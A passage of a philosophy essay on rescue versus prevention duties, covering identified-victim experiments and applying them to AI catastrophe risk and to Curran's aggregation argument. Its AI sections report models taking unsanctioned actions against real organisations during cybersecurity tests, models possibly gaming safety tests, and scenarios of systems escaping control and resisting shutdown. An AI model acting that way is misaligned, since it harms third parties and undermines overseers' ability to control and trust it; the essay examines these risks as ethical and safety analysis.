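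Holdo (2026) writes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that many people think Kaufmyn did what all citizens should be doing. This is a claim about duty, and it needs more support than a claim that the law should have excused her. Someone who makes it would have to show that blocking the doors was likely to reduce the danger and that people could not do their part in some other way. By the time she was sentenced, Kaufmyn was already demonstrating outside City Hall, because she thought it was up to the officials inside to stop the companies.

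## What experiments show about distance and identified victims

Both sides of this dispute argue from people's reactions to cases. Miller trusts the reaction that the passer-by must stop for the child, while Unger thinks many such reactions only show how conspicuous a need is. Psychologists have changed one feature of a case at a time to test what people respond to. But most measured how much people gave, or said they would give, rather than what people think they owe. Someone who gives $3 to one appeal and $1 to another may regard both gifts as optional.

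### Early experiments on identified victims

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four features that usually distinguish identified from statistical victims. In their first study, 127 students and members of the public read pairs of scenarios in which the same number of lives was at stake. Of these, 86 rated the importance of each scenario separately on a five-point scale.

| Feature of the scenario | Rated it more important with the feature | Rated it less important | Rated both the same |
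|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description of the victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Deaths certain rather than probable | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Larger share of the deaths prevented | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Victim already exposed to the danger | 12 | 24 | 50 |

The other 41 people compared the two scenarios in each pair directly. The preference for preventing certain deaths then almost disappeared (11 to 8), but the preference for preventing a larger share remained (21 to 3). In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, the share of deaths prevented was again the only one of the four features that seemed to matter, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

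The scenarios don't test Frick's view that concentrated risk gives a person a stronger claim, though the result may seem to support it. One road-safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular interchange, and the other would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Many more than 25 people may drive through the interchange, so each driver's risk could be tiny. People may have favoured the first programme because they like to see a problem solved completely. Jenni and Loewenstein also suggest that it may have seemed more effective or better value.

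Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, looked at whether identification has the same effect for groups. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University what they would give towards a drug, costing about $300,000, that would save either one sick child or eight. These are the average answers in shekels:

| What students knew about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
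| Only that they were ill | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Adding a name and photograph raised the average for one child but not for eight. The averages are noisy because each comes from a few dozen widely varying answers, but a second study with 112 students found the same pattern. In that study, the interaction between identification and the number of children accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers (a partial eta squared of .06). In a third study, 78 students could donate real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to a group of eight identified children.

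These results don't fit the principle that identified people have stronger claims, which implies that eight identified children should receive at least as much as one. If the results are sound, people were responding to a single individual, and a philosopher who defends priority for identified victims would have to call the weaker response to the group a mistake.

The best-known experiments used real donations to Save the Children. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a short survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation. Some letters showed Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others gave statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. In the first study, with 121 participants, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Identification had an effect size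 of .06 on the same measure as before. In a later study with 159 participants, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14, but gifts to Rokia fell to $1.43 when her letter also included the statistics.

The letters differed in more than identification. People who read about Rokia were told that their money would go to her, while those who read the statistics might have thought $5 would make no noticeable difference to three million hungry Zambians. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had avoided this problem by using a much weaker form of identification. They asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, and told people either that the charity had already selected the family or that it would select one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave more when the charity had already selected one.

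Small and colleagues also asked participants in the first study how much moral responsibility they felt to help. Although people gave more than twice as much to Rokia, their answers did not differ significantly between the two letters. A sample of 121 could easily miss a modest difference, but the result does not support the idea that people gave Rokia more because they thought they owed her more.

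### Larger samples and failed replications

Later work casts doubt on whether identifying a victim affects giving at all. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from earlier studies and found an average correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identification therefore explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. In one of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was .004. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child and asked for money.

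Even that small average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies and corrected for this bias, the estimate fell to .002, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They also repeated Small and colleagues' comparison in a preregistered experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The estimated effect size was .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003), so even the upper limit was a twentieth of the original .06. But the donations were hypothetical, while Small and colleagues' participants gave up real money.

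Another preregistered experiment repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 1,835 Americans. Neither identification nor the number of children made a detectable difference to how much people would give, how distressed they felt or how responsible they felt for helping. This experiment also used hypothetical donations and capped them at $5, and many people chose the maximum, which could have hidden a small effect. But people offered less to children who had Russian names and were described as Russian than to children described as American, and they felt less responsible for the Russian children. The method was therefore able to detect an effect of nationality.

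Some reviewers still treat the effect as established despite these failures. For example, Zhou (2026), in *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, explains it as an emotional shortcut. A safer conclusion is that a photograph of one needy child sometimes raises donations, but that identifying victims in general has little or no effect on giving.

### Rescue and prevention with equal stakes

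Hardly any experiments compare rescue with prevention while holding the expected number of lives fixed. Jenni and Loewenstein came closest, with two scenarios about a pesticide. In one, the pesticide has already poisoned somebody, who will die without quick treatment. In the other, it is about to poison a camper, who will die unless searchers find them first. Among people who rated the two differently, twice as many favoured saving the camper as favoured treating the poisoned person. But Jenni and Loewenstein point out that the camper could easily be saved by not spraying the field.

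Their second study removed this difficulty. In it, park rangers learn that a hiker either entered an area with a poisoned spring yesterday or will enter it tomorrow. Sending the search team would leave nobody for other emergencies. Participants gave the two searches about the same priority.

People therefore showed no preference for a victim whom the danger had already reached. But a hiker who will reach a poisoned spring tomorrow is already in serious danger, so finding him is more like rescue than like fencing a pond. The result suggests that it matters little whether the harm has begun, but it does not show how people would judge a danger ten years away. No experiment seems to vary only how soon the harm will happen, with its certainty, the number of lives and the availability of other helpers held fixed. Asking people what the surveyor owes in the two versions of the dam case would be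 a simple way to start.

Another of Jenni and Loewenstein's comparisons is closer to the choice a health service faces. Participants imagined running a hospital. Half imagined refusing an experimental treatment that had a 0.1% chance of saving a child with acute lead poisoning. The others imagined refusing to pay for a screening programme when there was a 0.1% chance that any child in the community would be exposed to fatal levels of lead. In both versions, a child then died. Participants said they would feel more responsible for the child who was refused treatment, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

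This is one of the few results about responsibility rather than giving, and it favours rescue. Strangely, people felt more responsible for the death they had less chance of preventing. The treatment would almost certainly have failed, while screening might well have found the other child in time. But the scenarios differ in several ways, including whether the administrator knew which child was in danger, so we cannot tell which difference made people feel more responsible.

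### Physical distance

Studies of distance have measured judgments of obligation more directly. We tend to get more direct information about nearby victims, to belong to the same group as them, and to be able to help them more effectively. In five experiments published in 2013 as *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*, the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann held these three factors constant and found that physical distance made no difference to how strongly people felt that someone was obliged to help.

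In *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) varied how near the agent's means of helping were to the victim, as Kamm does in her thought experiment about an agent with very long arms. They found that nearby means could increase people's sense of obligation. Distance itself may not explain this, since a lifebelt beside the pond is also more likely to arrive in time than one in the next town.

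*Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (Bauer, 2025), a blog post, reports a survey in which two students asked 630 people whether they would help a child with kidney failure by donating a kidney, or a third of their income for two years. People were as willing to help a child elsewhere in their federal state as one in their own neighbourhood, but less willing to help a child in a distant country in the Global South. If distance itself were responsible, one might expect willingness to decline somewhat within the country too. Nationality is an equally good explanation, and it would fit the lower offers to Russian children. The answers are also a poor guide to behaviour, because more people said they would give a kidney than money.

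Nagel and Waldmann's results are a problem for philosophers who think that distance matters in itself, because they suggest that most people don't share this intuition once the cases are properly matched. The results are compatible with Miller's view that closeness matters only because of what comes with it.

### The debunking argument

Critics of the distinction could use findings like these to argue that the common reaction to the pond is unreliable. The argument has three steps:

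1. People think they owe more to the victim in front of them because that victim is vivid, near or identified.
2. Being vivid, near or identified makes no moral difference.
3. A judgement that responds to something morally irrelevant gives no evidence about what we owe.

Our reaction to the pond would then give us no reason to think duties of rescue are stricter than duties of prevention.

Experiments can provide evidence that people respond to meeting a victim face to face, but not that the meeting is morally irrelevant. If psychologists showed that people blame a driver more for hitting a pedestrian on purpose than by accident, nobody would conclude that intentions are morally irrelevant, because we already think they matter. Miller would likewise predict the response to meeting a victim. To show that the meeting is irrelevant, a critic needs a moral argument, such as Singer's appeal to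 impartiality. If that argument succeeds, experiments can help explain why so many people misjudge the pond case, but they cannot replace the argument if it fails.

The critic also has to make the argument separately for each feature. Jenni and Loewenstein think it would be hard to defend giving priority to familiar victims, since who gets help would then depend on media coverage. They are less sure whether certainty should matter. They think fairness gives some reason to care how a risk is distributed, but not when the difference depends only on how the group is described. They say it would make little sense to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. A contractualist who measures claims by each person's risk might disagree even about this case, at least if doctors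 could tell who was susceptible.

Small and Loewenstein's housing appeal is a better case for the critic. It is hard to see why we should owe more to a family just because a charity has already picked it, when we know nothing else about it. But the participants were deciding how much to give, and may not have thought they owed the family anything.

The first step is also weaker than it used to be. If identification hardly affects giving in large samples, a critic can't explain the reaction to the pond as a general bias towards identified victims. But the failed replications give defenders of the distinction little support, because they don't show whether the reaction to the pond is sound. They measured donations of a few dollars to a cause that many others could support, so they are weak evidence about a child whom only one person can save.

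Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't establish that we owe more to statistical victims. Small and colleagues taught some participants about the identified-victim effect before asking for a donation. Average gifts to Rokia, the identified victim, fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. This is the opposite of what Singer and Unger want. Small and colleagues don't say that either amount is correct, because they consider only the inconsistency a bias.

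The lower gifts also don't show what people would conclude after careful moral thought. In another of their studies, with 165 participants, people who had just done simple calculations, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds, gave Rokia less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Doing such calculations may dull sympathy for a hungry child, but it doesn't help people judge what they owe her.

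## Whether AI catastrophe fits each account of rescue

Participants in these experiments judged cases involving a sick child, a lost hiker or a hungry family, and were not in danger themselves. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including whoever is deciding whether to help. It could also take years to develop, so an account of rescue might apply to it at one stage and not at another.

Researchers can look for ways to control AI systems years before anyone builds a dangerous one. Later, testers may find that a particular system would be dangerous to release. Later still, a system may escape its operators' control and start doing harm that they struggle to stop. The table shows whether each account implies a strict duty of rescue at each stage.

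| Account | Research years ahead | Dangerous system found in testing | Loss of control under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter (Miller) | No | No, though everyone may depend on the tester | Yes, for anyone who alone can stop it |
| Determinacy (Igneski) | No, helpers have latitude | Yes, for whoever can stop the release | Yes, if somebody knows what would work |
| Concentrated risk (Frick) | Each person's claim is weak | Strong claims if the risk is high | Strong claims only if help still works |
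| Mutual protection (Sterri and Moen) | No, institutions should handle it | Partly, as a duty to warn | Yes, unless everyone is disabled |
| Imminence | Disputed | The last chance to act may be near | Yes |

David Miller's duty of rescue requires an immediate threat and a rescuer who is close to the victim. A safety researcher sees possible victims every day, including her family and colleagues, but she doesn't come across any of them in peril, and thousands of other people could do similar work. A tester who alone knows about a dangerous flaw is more like Miller's drone operator, because everyone depends on her to speak up. But the threat isn't immediate, so on Miller's conditions she has no duty of rescue. That is as hard to believe as it was in the case of the engineer who knew that a dam would fail. If a system is already out of control and only one technician can shut it down, he has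 the duty even though he will never meet most of the people he saves.

On Igneski's view, the question is whether a particular person must do a particular thing. Years before a catastrophe, even specialists disagree about what would help. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, expect extra spending on controlling AI agents to help more than trying to give them the right goals. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, think an aggressive government policy response could avert catastrophe. Someone who wants to help can reasonably choose either. Once testers find a dangerous system, the required act is much more definite, because somebody has to stop the release. It could become less definite again after an actual loss of control, if nobody knows which countermeasure would work.

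Frick measures a person's claim by how much an act would improve that person's prospects. If a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, everyone alive has a claim to that reduction in their own risk. Each claim is a twentieth as strong as Bob's claim to a safety measure that cuts his risk from 3% to 1%. Frick doesn't add these claims together, though across eight billion people they amount to eight million lives saved in expectation. If testers find that a system has an even chance of killing everyone, and cancelling its release would remove the danger, each person has a claim to a cut of 50 percentage points. It is hard to think of an interest in releasing the system that could match that.

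Once people lose control of AI, everyone may be as close to death as Daniels's patient Alice, and on his view all their claims would then be as strong as possible. On Frick's measure, the claims may be very weak, because the best available countermeasure might barely lower the risk.

Sterri and Moen would probably leave early research to institutions, just as they would leave building a levee to them. Their model better supports a norm of warning others. A company that tells its rivals about a flaw can hope they will do the same in return, and sending the message takes little effort. Mutual help can also work in an emergency, but only if some people are unharmed and able to help. For instance, companies could lend engineers to a hospital network that an AI agent has broken into.

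Imminence is harder to judge, because people could lose control of an AI system long before anyone dies. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A system might gain control that nobody could take back, and kill people only years later. The moment of losing control would then be like the evening when water covers the crack in the dam, and the delay before anyone died would not weaken the duty to prevent that loss.

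### How near the danger is

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

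If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

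Models have also affected real organisations outside their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That search did not cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine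 of that test's 43 runs.

These incidents resemble a small loss of control, but people could still stop the systems. Kapoor and Narayanan describe rogue agents as "still far from causing serious harm" and incompetent at hiding their traces. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests.

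Estimates of the risk vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but is not based on data. In an older study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. They considered the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The concerned group estimated it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

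A 10% risk over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. That is slightly higher than the annual risk of dying from malaria for under-fives without nets in the areas GiveWell's grant covers. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is lower than most people's risk of dying on the roads.

Both figures are far below the near-certainty of harm in a standard rescue. Bensinger and colleagues do expect extinction, but only if somebody uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything. Even on their view, humanity is like a child still walking towards the pond, and stopping the child is prevention rather than rescue.

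### When prevention becomes rescue

In an AI catastrophe, as with rabies, the peril could be most obvious when help is least likely to work. Doctors can nearly always prevent rabies by vaccinating someone soon after a bite, but almost nobody survives once symptoms appear. Researchers have time to try several approaches before anyone builds a dangerous AI system, but nobody is in immediate danger then. Once the system has copied itself to computers around the world and resists attempts to shut it down, everyone is in danger, but perhaps nobody can do anything about it.

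Invented figures show why this matters for the duty of rescue.

| Stage | Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | Share of the risk that acting would remove | Cut in everyone's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research years ahead | 10% | 10% | 1 point |
| Dangerous system found in testing | 50% | 80% | 40 points |
| Loss of control under way | 99% | 1% | About 1 point |

Harm is near-certain only once control has been lost, but help is likely to work only during testing. A duty of rescue that requires both near-certain harm and help that is likely to work would therefore never apply, even though acting during testing would do forty times as much good as acting earlier or later. Someone who recognised strict duties only in a full emergency could wait until their help was almost worthless.

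The last row may be too pessimistic. Control might be lost gradually, or in only a few places, and engineers might be able to recover it. They would then have a duty of rescue, and the usual limit on how much a rescuer must sacrifice would matter less than it does in the pond case, since a technician who will die along with everyone else if the system keeps running can hardly refuse to shut it down because the attempt might kill him.

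The figures for testing may be too optimistic. If a model behaves well only because it has learned what testers look for, testing will not reveal the danger. The last good chance to prevent the catastrophe would then come during earlier research, when the risk still looks small and most people think helping is optional.

### Victims alive now and people not yet born

An event that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people who already exist. AI safety may therefore bear on rescue even for a deontologist who doubts that we owe anything to merely possible people. Such a deontologist might think otherwise because many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the vast number of people who might otherwise live in the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord offers several grounds for reducing existential risk, including concern for the people alive now.

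Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out how much that ground alone can justify. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% a decade if the rate stays constant. The world's population should stay under nine billion until 2035, so if a catastrophe happens before then, each person's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. An American alive today therefore has about a 1% risk of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

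They then consider a set of precautions against all three dangers. These would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and Shulman and Thornley assume that they would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

- Each person's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points (0.1 × 5/9, rounded down).
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
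- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.

People alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, so the precautions are worth funding even if we give no weight to people not yet born.

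Most of the money would go on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but don't say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk it would produce. By their method, $10 billion would be well spent if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 6,000 per decade if the risk is spread evenly, so the work would have to remove roughly a tenth of it. Nobody knows whether it would, but it could be worth trying even for someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is far too high.

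Contractualists reject adding up small benefits to different people, but in this case they can reach the same answer without doing so. The $400 billion comes to about $1,200 per American, and on the same figures the reduction in each person's own risk is worth about $1,960. One can therefore justify the policy to each person separately, as with Frick's vaccines, though a poor person might need to pay less. The argument fails if somebody has a much stronger claim to the money, as the dying patients in Emma Curran's work do.

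Children born before the catastrophe raise no special problem, just as children born before the dam bursts raise none. People who would never exist because humanity had died out raise a harder question.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, uses Scanlon's theory to explain when extinction would wrong someone. Someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject a principle. The loss of civilisation isn't a ground for rejection either, because Scanlon allows only personal reasons. The remaining grounds are pain and early death for people who do exist, and psychological harm such as despair at having no successors. On this view, humanity might die out without anyone being wronged if everybody freely chose not to have children, but someone who let an AI system kill everyone would wrong each of the victims.

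On Finneron-Burns's view, every living person has a claim to protection from AI, but the end of humanity would add nothing to the wrong of killing everyone alive, which many people find incredible. A contractualist can reply that Scanlon's theory covers only what we owe to one another, and that the end of humanity could be a terrible loss without wronging anyone further.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener accepts that we have reasons to care about people in the far future but argues that we should care less about them than about our contemporaries. He imagines the United States choosing between aid to Ukraine and investment in AI safety. If only the very long term mattered, the 43 million Ukrainians would be practically irrelevant to the decision. He rejects pure time preference as a way to avoid this conclusion, because if the universe froze tonight for a thousand years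 and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present for "tomorrow". He also thinks Mogensen's discounting for kinship is too weak, since our distant descendants are at least as closely related to us as complete strangers are, and we ought to care considerably about strangers.

Riedener relies instead on authenticity and meaning. In one of his examples, Leah teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and would much rather be a dancer. Her life seems inauthentic because she acts on values she doesn't appreciate. Riedener assumes that people in a million years will have friendships, art and virtues radically unlike ours. Since we can't really appreciate what would make their lives good, he thinks it would be inauthentic to care about them as much as about our contemporaries. He also argues that helping them would add much less meaning to our lives. He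 still thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

This argument does little to weaken the case for AI safety that rests on protecting people now alive. Riedener counts anyone alive in roughly the next two hundred years as a contemporary, which includes everyone in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. The choice between Ukraine and AI safety then looks much more like a choice between rescue and prevention, with millions of people already under attack on one side and everyone at some risk on the other. Authenticity also seems a poor guide to strict duties, since a passer-by must pull a stranger out of a pond even if he can't appreciate anything the stranger lives for.

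### Developers, governments, specialists and citizens

A company that builds a dangerous AI system is a source of the danger rather than a bystander to it, so its first duty is not to endanger people. Deontologists usually consider that duty stricter than a duty to help. It applies however distant the harm, as it does to someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". To answer that accusation, a company has to show that its safety research makes its systems safe enough. Pointing to how much it spends on the research isn't enough, just as a reckless driver can't answer a charge of recklessness by giving to a hospital.

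Not every risk breaches the duty, since everyone who drives slightly endangers other people. On an ex ante contractualist view, a company might justify a risk if each person could expect to gain from it overall. Suppose Hubinger's 10% estimate is right. A ten-year-old who would otherwise live another seventy years loses about seven years in expectation, while an eighty-year-old with nine years left loses less than one. An old or dying person might reasonably accept the gamble in the hope that AI will find a cure, but the child's parents might reasonably refuse it. The company would have to justify its work to the child, who has the most to lose.

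A company might say that if it doesn't build the system, somebody less careful will. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger is most likely to deploy a system. A company that trusts its own caution therefore has some reason to suspect that its estimate of the danger is too low.

The companies could also slow down together. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" development. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Igneski's idea of a collective duty fits a few leading developers better than the world's affluent donors, because the developers are few enough to negotiate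 and know what they would be agreeing to do.

Governments' duty to protect their citizens doesn't depend on an encounter or an emergency. They already pay for safer roads and cleaner air to reduce small risks spread over millions of people. If a government accepts the Department of Transportation's value for a life saved on the roads, it needs a reason to use a lower one for a life saved from AI. Uncertainty about whether a policy will work justifies spending less, but the lack of an identified victim doesn't.

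Specialists may choose whether to work on AI safety, much as a doctor may choose her field, but they lose that latitude when they find a particular danger that others don't know about. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, though it made no redactions. For the November review, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material affected its findings. If an evaluator found that a release would very probably kill people, and the company tried to suppress the finding, the evaluator would be in much the same position as the engineer who finds the faulty valve, and a promise of confidentiality would be a weak reason to keep quiet.

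Ordinary citizens usually have the most latitude. As in Miller's cases with many possible rescuers, no potential victim depends on any one voter or donor, and people can help by giving money, campaigning or changing jobs. Wynd Kaufmyn blocked OpenAI's doors, but someone who shared her fears and wrote to a senator instead would not have failed in a duty. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and does nothing about it for ten years is harder to excuse, because a person who never acts on an end hasn't really adopted it.

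## Choosing between dying patients and AI safety research

A donor who is free to decide whom to help still has to choose, because money spent on AI safety research can't also pay for medicine. The philosopher Emma Curran argues that the medicine usually has the better claim, even when the research would save more lives in expectation. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that we should often put the interests of people in the very far future first, but her main example concerns people alive now.

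### Ten patients against fifty expected lives

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment, which would almost certainly save them. Funding the research would halve a 1-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country.

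The expected number of deaths from AI is 100 (100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) without the donation and 50 with it. The research therefore saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

Curran accepts this arithmetic and allows that funding the research may do the most good, but she denies that Arthur ought to fund it. In another of her cases, which resembles Scanlon's Transmitter Room, a bystander can stop a train from running over an unconscious man, but doing so will make the passengers late. The bystander must stop the train, however many passengers there are.

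Some theories imply this verdict because they never allow claims to be added up. On others, known as partially aggregative theories, many weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is "relevant", meaning not too weak by comparison. On such a theory, saving ten people from quadriplegia can matter more than saving one from death, but saving any number of people from arriving late cannot. Curran argues that on both kinds of theory, Arthur should treat the patients.

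### The Sacrifice Test

Ex ante, judging by each person's chances, each patient has almost a whole life at stake, while each of the 100 million has very little. Curran puts the claim of each of the 100 million at a 1-in-a-million risk of death, but the donation removes only half of that risk, so it lowers each person's risk by 1 in 2 million. If Arthur may not add up claims, he must treat the patients.

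If he may add up relevant claims, he needs to know whether claims this small are relevant. Curran proposes a Sacrifice Test, based on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. One person's claim to avoid a harm is relevant to another's claim to avoid a worse harm only if the first person may refuse to suffer the lesser harm to spare the other. Nobody may refuse to endure a headache when enduring it would save a life, so headaches are irrelevant to deaths. Most people think you may refuse to give up a leg to save a life, so the loss of a leg passes the test.

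Curran's Risky Rescue case applies the test to risk. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet, and nobody else can help. Visibility is poor, so crossing carries a very small chance that a car will kill him. He must cross anyway. A very small risk of death therefore fails the test, and the claims of the 100 million count no more against the patients' claims than headaches would. Some people react differently when Harry must instead enter a lottery with a low risk of death to save the child, but Curran thinks everyday cases are a better guide than highly abstract ones.

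Harry surely must cross the road. But his case weighs one small risk against one large one, and a theory that adds up every claim would also require him to cross. The case doesn't show what to do when a great many people bear the small risk. Hope's largest rescue party, which loses about ten people to save one miner, is closer to that situation. If sending it would be wrong although each member could reasonably accept the risk, then we can't determine what we may ask of a large group just from what each person must accept for a stranger.

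### Why the research will almost certainly save nobody

If we judge ex post, by the harms people end up suffering, Arthur may seem to have a good reason to fund the research, because 50 people will die if he doesn't. Curran agrees that he would have a good reason if each of the 100 million people faced a separate risk. About 100 of them would then die without the research and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save 50 other people.

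But the risk is correlated, so either everybody in the country dies or nobody does. The donation has a 1-in-2-million chance of saving 100 million lives, and otherwise it saves none. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims to be saved from death, each discounted by 99.99995%. The patients' claims need hardly any discount, so each is stronger than any one of those 100 million.

She thinks partially aggregative theories must agree. Arthur can't tell the patients that letting them die will save others, because he is almost certain that it won't save anyone. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Curran points out that someone free to add up claims could add first and discount afterwards, which gives the figure of fifty again. Someone who assesses each claim separately has to discount first.

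Discounting in this way protects a donor from Pascal's Mugging, in which someone asks for money to avert an enormous but very improbable disaster and can always describe one large enough to justify the payment. But it also means, as in Steuwer's gas case, that a danger can matter less because it would kill everyone together. A woman in Arthur's country has the same chance of dying whether her risk is separate or shared, so she could fairly ask why her claim should be weaker because her neighbours would die with her.

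### Curran's replies and a rival view

One objection is that many catastrophic risks are far greater than 1 in a million. Curran replies that claims are weak because we can reduce a risk by only a tiny amount, which can be true even of a large risk. We have little reliable control over the far future, so most attempts to improve it will barely change anyone's chances. She allows exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, and accepts that small improvements to future people's prospects may deserve extra weight if those people will be very badly off.

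The reply works better for the far future than for AI. If AI could become dangerous within ten years, our poor control over the next hundred thousand years is irrelevant. Research might still achieve very little, depending on what kind of research it is.

Kacper Kowalczyk suggested another objection to Curran. Perhaps we should decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. The 100 million claims would then be claims against death, as relevant as the patients' own, and after we added and discounted them, they would outweigh the patients' claims. Curran answers with the case of a remote island with one inhabitant. A new flight path over the island would save many passengers a lot of time, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will crash and kill him. If his claim counts as a full claim against death when we decide what is relevant, the passengers' convenience becomes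 irrelevant, and we may never impose even the smallest risk of death for the sake of convenience.

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) argues that small risks of death can be relevant to certain death. In its main case, we can protect either eight million New Yorkers, who face a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them will be killed, or a hundred Texans, who face certain death. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation. Francis first imagines a lottery that will certainly kill 800 of the New Yorkers, chosen at random. We can either stop it or save one Californian from certain death. He thinks we must clearly stop it, although each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, so a risk that small must be relevant to certain death. He then replaces the lottery with a single event that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight million and otherwise kills no one. Each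 person's risk is the same, and he holds that whether a person's claim is relevant can't depend on how many others we would help at the same time, so the New Yorkers' claims are still relevant.

On the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research. Francis can also permit the flight path, because he distinguishes whether a claim stays relevant beside stronger claims from whether it makes weaker claims irrelevant. A small risk of death stays relevant beside certain death because death is so bad, but death is too unlikely for that risk to make the passengers' convenience irrelevant.

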